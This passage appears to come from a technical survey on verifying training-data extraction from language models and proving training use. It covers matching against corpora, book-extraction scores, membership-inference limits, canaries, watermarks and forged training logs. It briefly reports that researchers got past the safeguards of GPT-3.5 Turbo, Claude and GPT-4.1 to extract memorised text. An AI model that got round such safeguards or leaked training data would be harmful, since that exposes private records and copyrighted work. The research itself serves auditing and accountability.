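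Cohen and colleagues argue that counting only matches that would be unlikely in another collection is not enough, because no single cut-off suits every case. For example, if the data are random bits and the attacker has to guess one of them, any guess has a 50% chance of being right for any dataset.

Their solution, which they call Narcissus resiliency, compares the attacker with itself. Imagine a second dataset T, drawn from the same source as S but not used in training. A training method is resilient if, for every attacker,

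P[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε · P[R(T, z) = 1] + δ.

The attacker's output must not match the real training set, S, much more often than it matches the unused one, T. A copy of the Mona Lisa matches both, so it doesn't count against the method. But if an attacker's output matches a private photograph in S 80% of the time and something in T once in a million, then with δ = 0 the method passes only if e^ε is at least 800,000, which is almost no protection.

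This definition judges a training method, but an outsider usually faces one finished model. For that case, Cohen and colleagues compare the length of two computer programs. One program, A, produces the sample with the model's help. The other is the shortest program that produces it without the model, and its length is K. The quality of the extraction is

1 − |A| / K,

where |A| is the length of A, including any prompt. If a page takes at least 1,200 bytes to produce without the model and 120 with it, the quality is 0.9. If a list of numbered chapters takes 60 bytes without the model and 50 with it, the quality is only 0.17. Reading the newspaper in Cowen's toothpick would score about zero.

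Nobody can calculate K in general. Compression software can show that a short program exists, but its failure to compress a text doesn't prove that none exists. The 799 digits of pi that GPT-2 produced look random to such software, yet a short program can calculate them. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient test can avoid this problem.

Their formula and n-gram overlap can give opposite results. The scrambled article about Lyles shares no long n-gram with the training data, but it scores well as an extraction because a short prompt makes the model produce it. A common five-word phrase is in the training data but scores badly, because it is about as easy to write without the model. The formula measures whether the model supplied the text and doesn't check the training set, so a claim that the text was in the training data still needs separate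 evidence.

### How close a match each use needs

For privacy, a recovered sample has to attach the right fact to the right person, and its wording hardly matters. A paraphrase of Anna Berg's note reveals her medicine as well as an exact copy would. A composite that gives someone else's medicine as hers doesn't recover her record, though it could still harm her. Under the GDPR's accuracy rule, she could complain about it without showing that it matched anything in the training set.

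Another test, from the GDPR, is whether data can single a person out. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim formalized this idea. As Cohen and colleagues restate it, the attacker finds a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset. This can happen by luck. In a random group of 365 people, "born on 3 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. An attack therefore has to single people out noticeably more often than a description chosen without the model would.

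Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so the wording matters whether or not the content is true. A near-duplicate of a long passage is usually enough, even with different punctuation or a few changed words. Showing that the model reproduces the passage is easier than showing that the company trained on the book itself, because the model may have learned the passage from quotations. Even access to the training data may not be enough to show that the book was used. Liu imagines an author who receives 10 trillion tokens from a developer and has to search them. An exact search would miss paraphrases and translations, and comparing everything by meaning would be too expensive.

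How accurate a recovered sample must be for an attacker depends on what is being stolen. A password must be right to the last character, but the attacker can check it by trying it. Someone stealing images to train a rival model can accept small errors. A classifier trained on the faces that Amit and colleagues retrieved was almost as accurate as one trained on the originals. The company whose images were stolen would find it harder to prove the theft, because it must show that they came from its own collection and not from another copy of the same pictures.

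## Checking a recovered sample against a reference

To show that a recovered sample is authentic, testers have to compare it with a reference outside the model. The best reference is the training set, but most companies keep theirs secret, so testers often have to use a weaker one.

| Reference | What a match shows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The training set | The sample was in the data | The developer, anyone it gives access to, or everyone if the data are public |
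| A stand-in corpus | The text exists in public collections like those developers train on | Anyone with the collections and enough computing power |
| A published work | The output copies the work, or something that quotes it | Anyone with a copy |
| The record's own structure | The record is well formed or, for a cryptographic key, genuine | Anyone who knows the rule or the matching public key |

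### Searching the training set

To confirm which GPT-2 samples were authentic, outside researchers had to rely on OpenAI to search its training data. When a training set is open, anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares answers from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with the models' full training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process an average answer of 458 tokens.

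The tool is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Suppose the data consist of "the cat saw the dog run". The sorted list starts with "cat saw the dog run" and ends with "the cat saw the dog run" and "the dog run". A search for "the dog barked" falls between those last two entries. One of these neighbours must begin with the longest match, which here is "the dog". Repeatedly halving the list finds the right place in about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

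OLMoTrace searches for matches starting from every token in an answer and keeps those made up of the rarest words. No match runs past the end of a sentence, so a copied page shows up as a series of separate sentences. The user has to open the source document to see whether the sentences are consecutive.

Liu and colleagues warn that a training document that matches a model's output did not necessarily cause it. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In another, OLMo calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The training data contained the same line of working, but a model that can do arithmetic could have written it anyway.

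Exact search also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, each of which interrupts an exact match. The tool handled seven-token fragments well because they rarely contained a renamed variable. For fragments longer than 15 tokens, it matched only short pieces that many documents share, and it no longer ranked the true source first.

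Any developer can search its own data in this way, because the core of OLMoTrace is open source. *Mimir* (2026) reports a similar audit of its own small language model. Each test gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 64. The output matched in 5,562 of 136.6 million tests, or 0.0041%. An AI model sorted the matches and a person reviewed them. Only 61 contained coherent prose, and one more, a predictable continuation of a repetitive traditional song, was classed as expressive writing. Sampling might have recovered more than greedy decoding did.

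Much of what such searches confirm is of little interest, as with GPT-2. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined the longest matches between several open models and their training data. The matches for Comma were mostly software licences, code templates and publishers' front matter, and those for OLMo 3 included coding exercises and wiki pages.

### A stand-in for a secret training set

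OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so in 2023 Nasr and colleagues built a substitute from four public collections that developers use to train language models, about 9 terabytes of text. After getting past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, they searched this corpus for passages from its output. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different training examples. The longest had over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service.

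The researchers counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. To choose this length, they compared the largest public collection with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive output such as blank space and lists of numbers, which can match at any length.

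A match of this kind shows that the text was circulating on the web in the form the model produced. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the model almost certainly trained on some copy of the text, but the match does not show that OpenAI used any of the four collections.

Failing to find a match shows much less than finding one, because the corpus covers only part of the web. The researchers took 494 outputs and searched Google for them by hand. They found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in the corpus, so the automatic check missed more than half. Part of this gap arises because the manual search also accepted nearly identical text. A web page can also be newer than the model, and may contain text that someone copied from a chatbot.

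By extrapolating from smaller versions of their corpus, Nasr and colleagues also predicted that doubling the full corpus would reveal about 20% more memorised text. The manual search found 114% more. They had assumed that new data would resemble the old, but a search engine covers many kinds of page that the four collections lack.

More queries could also have recovered more training data. By a Good-Turing estimate, the model had memorised at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences from the corpus. If it behaved like GPT-Neo under heavier querying, the total would be in the hundreds of millions.

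A stand-in corpus can distort comparisons between models. By this measure, 0.515% of the tokens from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, were copied, compared with 0.069% for Falcon 7B, which is the same size. The corpus may have been more like Mistral's training data than Falcon's, though the researchers doubted that this could explain the whole difference.

The researchers also used the corpus to check personal information. They examined 15,000 outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, and looked up what they found. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained details that were in the corpus. The researchers treated the rest as inventions, but some may have been real details from pages that the corpus lacked. A match is also weaker evidence for a common name, which would be in any collection of this size, than for a distinctive detail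 such as a full email address.

Matching each passage to a real document does not authenticate the whole output. Some outputs merged two memorised texts, such as the GPL and MIT software licences, so long stretches matched real documents but no single document contained the full text.

The researchers then used the confirmed samples as known pieces of OpenAI's training data. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the 1,000 longest samples, each without its last 50 tokens, and asked it to complete them. It completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had produced all of them in the earlier test. A related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. A data owner who prompts a chatbot with the start of a text may therefore recover almost none of the rest, even if the model has memorised it.

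### Extracting whole books

A published book is a smaller reference than a web corpus, but a tester can choose it in advance and measure how much of it the model reproduces. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the US, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised well, so the results don't represent books in general.

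They began with a short seed text, usually the first sentence or two of the book. They gave the model the first part of the seed and asked it to continue word for word. If one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the rest of the seed, they moved to the second stage and repeatedly asked for more, without giving the model any further text from the book. They stopped when the model refused, wrote something like "THE END", or reached the request limit.

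The table shows the researchers' best-known results, for the first Harry Potter novel. Near-verbatim recall is the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. The researchers had to get past safeguards only for Claude and GPT-4.1.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
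| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 |

Claude also returned at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs returned 10% or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. For example, 4.0% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter. The settings also differed between models, so the table does not show which model had memorised the most.

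### How near-verbatim recall works

For a whole book, exact comparison would be too strict, and counting every shared phrase would be too lenient. Ahmed and colleagues' score lies between these extremes:

1. Find the longest run of words that is identical in the book and the output, then repeat the search in the text before and after it. This gives a list of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
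2. Merge neighbouring blocks if at most two words separate them in each text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word. Then drop blocks of fewer than 20 words.
3. Merge again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by no more than three. Then drop blocks of fewer than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the number of words in the book.

If m is the number of matching words that remain and |B| is the length of the book,

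near-verbatim recall = m / |B|.

Suppose the original text has 1,000 words, and the output contains a matching block of 90 words, then one wrong word, then a matching block of 60. The two blocks merge and count as 150 words, excluding the wrong word. A stray match of 15 words elsewhere isn't counted. Recall is 150/1,000, or 15%.

The thresholds make the score conservative. If 12 wrong words, rather than one, separated the two blocks, the blocks would not merge. Neither has 100 words, so both would be dropped and recall would be zero. The score also leaves out passages that the model returns in the wrong order.

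Recall doesn't measure how reliable the output is. In the example, recall is 15% whether the model wrote 300 words or 30,000. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% even though it repeated long stretches of the novel. A reader can find and discard the extra text by checking it against the book, but without the book has to guess which parts are real.

Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they inferred that the books were in it from the length of the matches. The seed was short, the later prompts contained nothing about the book, and every passage they counted had at least 100 matching words, so memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. They claim only that the matching passages were in the training data, except for the four books that Claude returned almost whole, where they claim the whole book was. The match doesn't show which copy a company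 used, because these books are in several widely shared collections.

### Controls from after the training cutoff

A method that appears to extract text should fail on text the model can't have seen. Ahmed and colleagues tried the same procedure on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025. The four models' latest training cutoff was January 2025. None of the models could continue the opening, so the test ended at the first stage.

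This is weaker support than it may seem. *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, also failed the first stage on all four models, although it is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have used for training. So one failure doesn't distinguish a book the models never saw from one they may have seen but couldn't continue. And because the control never reached the second stage, the researchers had no long output from it to check whether their score produces false matches.

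Cooper and colleagues turned controls of this kind into a formal test. The tester collects N passages from after the cutoff that resemble the suspect passage in source, format and length, and gives every passage a score, such as the probability of the model producing it. If c of the controls score at least as high as the suspect, then

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1).

A small p means that the suspect passage is unusually easy for the model to produce. Suppose there are 999 controls and two of them score at least as high as the suspect. Then p is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The passage would count as memorised if the tester chose a false positive rate of 1% in advance, but not at 0.1%, which would require the suspect to score higher than all 999 controls.

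The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With one control, p can't be lower than 1/2, so a single unseen novel can't by itself establish a low false positive rate for whole books. The rate also applies to each passage separately, so testing 10,000 unseen passages at a false positive rate of 0.1% should produce about ten false positives.

The test automatically accounts for prompts that give the answer away. Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not. The model copied both sets equally well, so its success with the training passages was no evidence of memorisation. They also searched for a short prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The search succeeded, but it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long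 after the model was trained.

Good controls can be hard to find. A new book may quote an old one. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The model has memorised the poem, so the quotations score highly and raise the threshold for the book under test. Cooper and colleagues removed them. Leaving them in would have hidden some memorised passages but would not have led to false claims. Sherlock Holmes has no close control, because there are no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. A tester could use recent mysteries by other authors, but would have to say that the comparison was looser.

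### Short matches and newer models

Depending on the threshold, a study can report recovering almost a whole book or almost nothing. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books after fine-tuning the models on other books. It prompted them with a summary of each part of a test book, generated 100 outputs per part, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book.

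Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is not valid. It adds up, across all outputs, any run of five words that matches anywhere in the book. In the 1,000-word example, 60 scattered five-word matches would give 30% coverage but zero near-verbatim recall. The summaries also supplied names, events and sometimes exact phrases. The researchers removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model can still build a matching sentence from separate words in the summary.

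The study's own results support this criticism. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was 20% to 51% even though no output shared a run of more than 20 words with the passage it was meant to reproduce. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories, they described the result as almost no extraction, yet coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%. They did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, a test that would have shown how much coverage to expect without memorisation.

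Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that the longest matches are real extraction. One was about 460 words long, far too long to assemble from a summary. The dispute is over how much of each book the models had memorised. Cooper also estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500, and notes that putting the fragments in order would require a copy of the book.

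All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and tests on newer ones are much less direct. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had models including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol write research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Some of the originals were from 2019 and had probably been in the training data. Outside the abstracts, the GPT models' papers shared almost no runs of 13 words with the originals. This suggests that the models don't copy such papers when asked to write their own, but they weren't asked to recite the originals.

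Cooper's September 2026 note still cites the January study for extraction from commercial models. Researchers could not repeat it exactly on Claude Fable 5.2, because the study set the temperature to zero, which customers can't do with that model.

Evidence from the New York Times lawsuit shows how much the result depends on who writes the prompts. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying from the news organisations' works, about one in 833,000. The publishers' experts got rates in the same range or lower. They also sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models that OpenAI had not released to the public. These produced parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in dispute and, on average, less than 4.4% of each. The conversations show how often ordinary users receive copied text,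 but they are weak evidence about whether a model has memorised a particular article, since few users ask for one.

### Private records without a copy

The book method requires a copy of the target, first to supply the seed and then to calculate recall. An outsider looking for an unknown medical note has no copy. Even if the model returns the right note, the outsider can't score it, because they don't know which words match or how long the original is.

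A stand-in corpus doesn't help either, because a note that has never left the hospital will not be in any public collection. A search will find no match for it, whether the recovered text is a perfect copy or a complete invention. Public sources can confirm only the parts of the record that were never secret. An outsider might find Anna Berg's name and date of birth on a website, but that would not show that she takes simvastatin.

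As with *Sandman Slim*, a model may write a convincing substitute for the original text. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote a scene with the right characters, a pale shape moving among the trees, and a sword fight in the snow, but recall was exactly zero. An invented medical note with a real diagnosis and a normal dose could be just as convincing.

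A patient who has the note is in a better position, but the thresholds designed for books don't suit short records. Anna Berg's note has only 12 words, so even a perfect copy would score zero for near-verbatim recall and be too short for the 50-token rule. The combination of her name, date of birth and dose is distinctive, so a match could still be strong evidence. But the tester would have to measure how often the model produces the right details for comparable patients whose notes it wasn't trained on, and the patient has no access to those notes.

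The hospital could check the output against its records, and a regulator might require it to. A thief can hardly ask.

### Checks built into a record

Some records can be checked using only their own contents. For example, the last digit of a bank card number, called the check digit, is calculated from the others by the Luhn algorithm. To check a number, one doubles every second digit, starting with the one next to the check digit and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. All the digits, including the check digit, must then add up to a multiple of 10. In the shortened number 596, doubling the 9 gives 18, and subtracting 9 gives 9 again. The total is 5 + 9 + 6 = 20, so the number is valid. The number 597 is invalid because its total is 21.

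Anyone can run this check, but passing it proves little. One in ten random numbers passes, so about 100 of 1,000 invented card numbers would pass. A model that has learned the rule could do better than chance. Software manuals also print card numbers that pass the check, for testing payment systems, and a model may have memorised one of those.

Longer checks are much harder to pass by luck. Nasr and colleagues recovered an exact Bitcoin address from ChatGPT. Traditional Bitcoin addresses include a 32-bit check, which a random string has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. Payments to and from an address are public, so anyone can also see whether people have used it. The researchers also recovered web links containing long random codes, and a working link of that type would be almost impossible to invent.

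The strongest check is possible when the recovered sample is a private key whose public key is known. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose the product is 3,233 and a model returns 61. Dividing 3,233 by 61 gives exactly 53, so the attacker has found both primes. A wrong guess such as 59 would leave a remainder. Real keys commonly use products of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor by guessing, so someone who has never seen the private key can be practically certain that a recovered one is genuine.

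Even this check doesn't show where the model got the key, since an employee may have posted it on a public website by mistake. The check also covers only the key, so if the output names the server the key unlocks, that name could be wrong.

Most private records contain a part that outsiders can check and a part that they can't. For example, a patient's NHS number in England ends in a check digit, and about ten in eleven invented numbers would fail the check. A number that passes may belong to a real patient, but the result doesn't depend on the diagnosis the model wrote beside it.

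## Proving training use when the training data are secret

A patient or publisher who already holds a text may want to convince a judge that a company trained on it. If the company keeps its training set closed, the obvious tool is membership inference, for example checking whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no such test can serve as proof against a large commercial model. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose team recovered customers' fine-tuning questions.)

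### The false positive argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A positive result is convincing only if the test has a known and low false positive rate.
2. That rate depends on how the model would have behaved if the company had trained it without the text.
3. An outsider can't observe this, because the training set and method are secret and retraining a large model costs too much.
4. An outsider therefore can't show that the false positive rate is low, so a positive result doesn't prove training use.

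To make step 2 exact, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the company has collected a dataset D containing the text x. It flips a coin and, on heads, removes x before training. If f is the trained model, T(f, x) its score on the text, and S the range of scores that count as positive, the false positive rate is

P[T(f, x) ∈ S], for f trained on D without x.

Here the text is fixed and the training run varies, but an accuser has only one finished model and can try any number of texts on it.

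The demand for a low false positive rate is hard to reject, because a newspaper may test thousands of articles, and even a small rate would then produce many false accusations. The dispute is over whether something else can replace the model that the company never trained.

### Stand-ins for the missing model

Many researchers estimate a membership test's false positive rate by running it on texts published after the model was trained. If the test flags 1% of these, they report a rate of 1%. But newer articles mention new people and events, so the model can find them less probable than older articles even if it trained on neither. Debeshee Das and others found that, in several published benchmarks, simple classifiers with no access to the model distinguished training texts from other texts better than the membership tests did.

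Even with a perfectly matched set of later texts, the false positive rate measured on them can differ from the rate for x. Suppose half of all possible training runs without x would produce a model that scores x like a training text, but no run would do this for the later texts. A check on 1,000 later texts would then find no false positives, even though the false positive rate for x is 50%.

These objections matter most when the scores are close. Cooper and colleagues also used later books as controls, but for strongly memorised passages the gap in scores was far too wide for a change of topic or style to explain.

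Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tried to remove the differences by comparing scientific papers from the month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could no longer separate the two groups. But this helps only with texts from the month before the cutoff. The company may have downloaded its papers a year earlier, and then neither group was in the training data. Recent texts have also had little time to spread, so the model is less likely to have memorised them. And the cutoff date may be wrong, so some of the later papers may have been used in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include material from after its official cutoff.

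Pratyush Maini and colleagues suggested that authors compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But a final version usually reads better than a draft, so a model could assign it a higher probability even without training on it. Zhang and colleagues think a more serious problem is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web.

They illustrate this by supposing that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, so that the book could equally well have been "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". If a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its data and trained a model on the rest, the model would still give the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book. A fair comparison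 would require changing the name everywhere on the web and training another model.

Few texts have been as influential as Harry Potter. An article that nobody quoted would suit this test much better, but the accuser would have to show that nobody had quoted it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that standard tests can't distinguish training on one exact record from training on similar ones, so a high score doesn't prove an individual copyright claim.

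### An experiment with the missing model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, supplied the missing model. The Allen Institute for AI has released its OLMo 2 1B model along with the training data and the order in which they were used. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They drew these documents from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, flipping a coin to decide which document in each pair to include. The institute's original model, trained without the added documents, provided the comparison.

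Even with this ideal comparison, a document used only once in training was hard to identify. It scored higher than an unused document 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the training documents. Refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing.

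A test this weak can mislead even when its false positive rate is known. Suppose a company trained on 1,000 of a publisher's 10,000 articles. A test with a 3.8% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 38 of the articles used and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 others, so about 70% of the flagged articles would not have been used in training.

The experiment also showed the Harry Potter effect in practice. Scientific papers that the researchers had left out of the training data became about 4% more probable per token because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. Training on a paper itself added only about 2%.

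Collections are easier to detect than single documents. The test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate. It needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public version from before the final stage. The test also caught most individual papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

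This supports Zhang and colleagues about single texts, since even the exact comparison they say an outsider lacks would often not show whether a text was used in training. It is more encouraging for a newspaper with thousands of articles, but the newspaper would need similar texts that the company definitely hadn't used, a closely related comparison model and the probability of every token. The comparison model is the hardest of these to get when the commercial model is secret.

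Membership tests can also miss real use. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) considers a dispute in which the accused company paraphrased its training texts beforehand. The researchers had AI models write three paraphrases of each narrative section, and chose the one that best kept the meaning while sharing few words with the original. They then fine-tuned a language model on the chosen paraphrases. Nine membership tests became much less accurate, although some still detected a signal in certain set-ups. In a sense the tests were right, because the model hadn't trained on the original wording, but an author might still object to a company training on machine paraphrases of their work.

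*What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an honest developer that collects text from the web, where someone else has planted material designed to make membership tests fail. The tests remained unreliable even when close variants of training texts counted as members.

### Drawing a canary at random

A data owner who plans ahead can do without the missing model by adding a random string, called a canary, to the text before publishing it. The owner draws this string, x, from a set X of equally likely strings. Later, the owner uses the model to score every string in X and counts the result as positive if x is among the k most probable.

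Suppose the company didn't train on the canary and the canary didn't affect the training in any other way. The company would then have produced the same model whichever string the owner had drawn. At most k strings can be in that model's top k, so the chance that the owner happened to draw one of them is at most k/|X|. This is true of every model the company could have produced, so it is also true on average:

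false positive rate ≤ k/|X|.

If a newspaper gives an article a random nine-digit identifier as a canary, the set X of possible strings contains a billion members. The chance that the real identifier ranks first by luck is at most one in a billion. With only 1,000 possible strings, the chance that the real one ranks in the top ten by luck is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. These limits hold even if the model treats some strings strangely, because the owner drew the canary without regard to the model.

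Scoring a billion identifiers would be expensive, but the owner can instead compare the real one with 999 others drawn at random. The real one would then have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking first by luck. Even this requires the service to show the probability of text the caller chooses, and many commercial services don't.

An owner who can see only the model's text output could turn off web search, give the model the words before the identifier and ask it to continue. If the model was not trained on the identifier, 100 guesses have at most a 100-in-a-billion chance of including it.

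Several weak results can also combine into strong evidence. Suppose a newspaper puts a different canary in each of 20 articles, and ten of them rank in the top tenth of their sets. Each canary has a 10% chance of ranking that high by luck, but the chance that ten or more of the 20 would do so is only about seven in a million.

The guarantee depends on the owner's conduct as well as the company's. An owner who could choose the "random" string after seeing the model would always win, so a court would want evidence of how and when the string was drawn, such as a sealed record made before publication. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the code of a web page, where readers won't see it. If another site copies the page and its code, a positive result would still show that the company trained on the article, but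 not that it got the article from the newspaper's site.

The bigger difficulty is getting the model to memorise the canary. A company that keeps only the visible text of web pages will discard the canary, and a model seldom memorises a random string that it sees once. Repeating the string in thousands of articles would make memorisation more likely but also make the string easier to filter out. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the company left the article out of the training data.

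Meeus and colleagues had already proposed planting "copyright traps" of this kind, but without a rank test or a limit on false positives. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes five types of canary that neither readers nor automatic scanners should notice, with a controlled false positive rate suitable for court. Its estimates of how well the canaries work come from earlier studies of membership inference.

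### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random signal through the whole text instead of putting it in one string. In a common design, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a program rewrites the text to use more green words. A model that trains on enough of this text will also use green words slightly more often.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green. In 100 tokens of a model's output, we'd expect about 50 green ones. If the token choices are independent, 70 or more green tokens would occur by chance about one time in 25,000. In real text they aren't independent, so it is safer to repeat the count with 999 unused random keys and see where the real key ranks among them. The rank bound then applies, with the key as the canary.

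Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a watermark with high confidence when it covered as little as 5% of the training text. A 5% share is realistic when a company fine-tunes a model on one publisher's archive, but much less so when a model is trained from scratch. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens before its final stage, and 5% of that is 200 billion tokens, or 200 million articles of 1,000 tokens each.

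Other designs test the owner's documents directly instead of relying on the model's general word choice. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) tests whether a company trained on a rights holder's collection as a whole, rather than on any single document. The owner alters every document in the collection before release. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a language model rephrases each document several times, using a different watermark key each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the company's model consistently gives the public versions a higher probability than the private ones, the company probably trained on them.

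This comparison is better than the one with unpublished drafts because a random key distinguishes the versions and none is more finished than the others. But the model may still have learned the public version from another website that quotes it.

*Perturb Your Data* (2025) also uses watermarked paraphrases. The researchers trained a version of Pythia with 410 million weights on the watermarked data and compared it with the ordinary version, a control that disputes over commercial models lack. At a significance threshold of 0.0001, the test didn't detect the watermark in the ordinary version. None of these methods can help with a text that its owner has already published without a mark.

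### Why a long extraction counts as proof

For existing texts, Zhang and colleagues accept only extraction as proof. If P is the set of prompts the accuser has tried and U is the set of plausible outputs, all about equally likely, then a model that never saw the text has about a 1/|U| chance of producing it from any one prompt. Over all the prompts,

false positive rate ≲ |P|/|U|.

The number of plausible outputs grows exponentially with length. If each token carries b bits of uncertainty, a text of L tokens has about 2^(bL) plausible versions. The table shows the result for 50 tokens and 10,000 prompts.

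| Uncertainty per token | Plausible outputs | Limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^-27 |
| 0.5 bits | 34 million | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 bits | 32 | None, since 10,000/32 is more than 1 |

Chance cannot explain the result at 2 bits per token, but at 0.1 bits, which might describe a list of numbered chapters, the result proves nothing. Trying more prompts weakens the accuser's evidence only slightly, because doubling the number of prompts cancels one bit, or half a token of ordinary prose.

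The formula's weak point is its assumption that all outputs are equally likely. Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with a standard 50-token disclaimer half the time, and otherwise with one of 2^198 equally likely texts. Its average uncertainty is 100 bits, or 2 bits per token, so the formula gives the reassuring figure in the top row. Yet anyone who tries the prompt a few times will almost certainly get the disclaimer.

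The accuser actually needs the chance that a model trained without this text would produce it. The accuser doesn't have such a model, but here a very rough estimate is good enough. If the figure of 8 × 10^-27 were too low by a factor of a billion billion, the chance would still be below one in 100 million. A membership test that relies on a few percentage points has no such margin for error.

Zhang and colleagues report no known false positives in studies that used long, unpredictable texts and short or unrelated prompts. But the formula doesn't cover prompts that contain much of the answer.

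Extraction also doesn't fully solve the Harry Potter problem, since a model can learn a passage from websites that quote it. A long extraction is therefore strong evidence that the company trained on the words, but weaker evidence that it trained on the owner's copy.

### Forged training records

A company accused of training on a particular record might produce a training log that doesn't contain it. Such a log lists the batch of data used at each step and the model's weights before and after. To verify the log, an expert repeats the steps and checks that the weights come out almost the same. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how a company could forge such a log.

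The forger looks for other records that would have changed the weights in the same way. Suppose a batch contains two records that would change one weight by 3 and 1, an average of 2. Two different records that would change it by 2.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so swapping them in leaves the step unchanged. A real model has too many weights for an exact match, so the forger tries many batches without the disputed record and keeps the one whose effect is closest to the original. The company then presents the altered log as a "proof of repudiation", evidence that it could have obtained the same model without the record.

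Kong and colleagues forged valid logs for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 87.8% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. The method failed for images unlike the rest of the training set, because no other images would have changed the weights in the same way. It is therefore easier to deny training on a common photograph than on an unusual medical record. The method is also a poor answer to extraction, because if a model recites a novel, a log that omits the novel looks suspicious.

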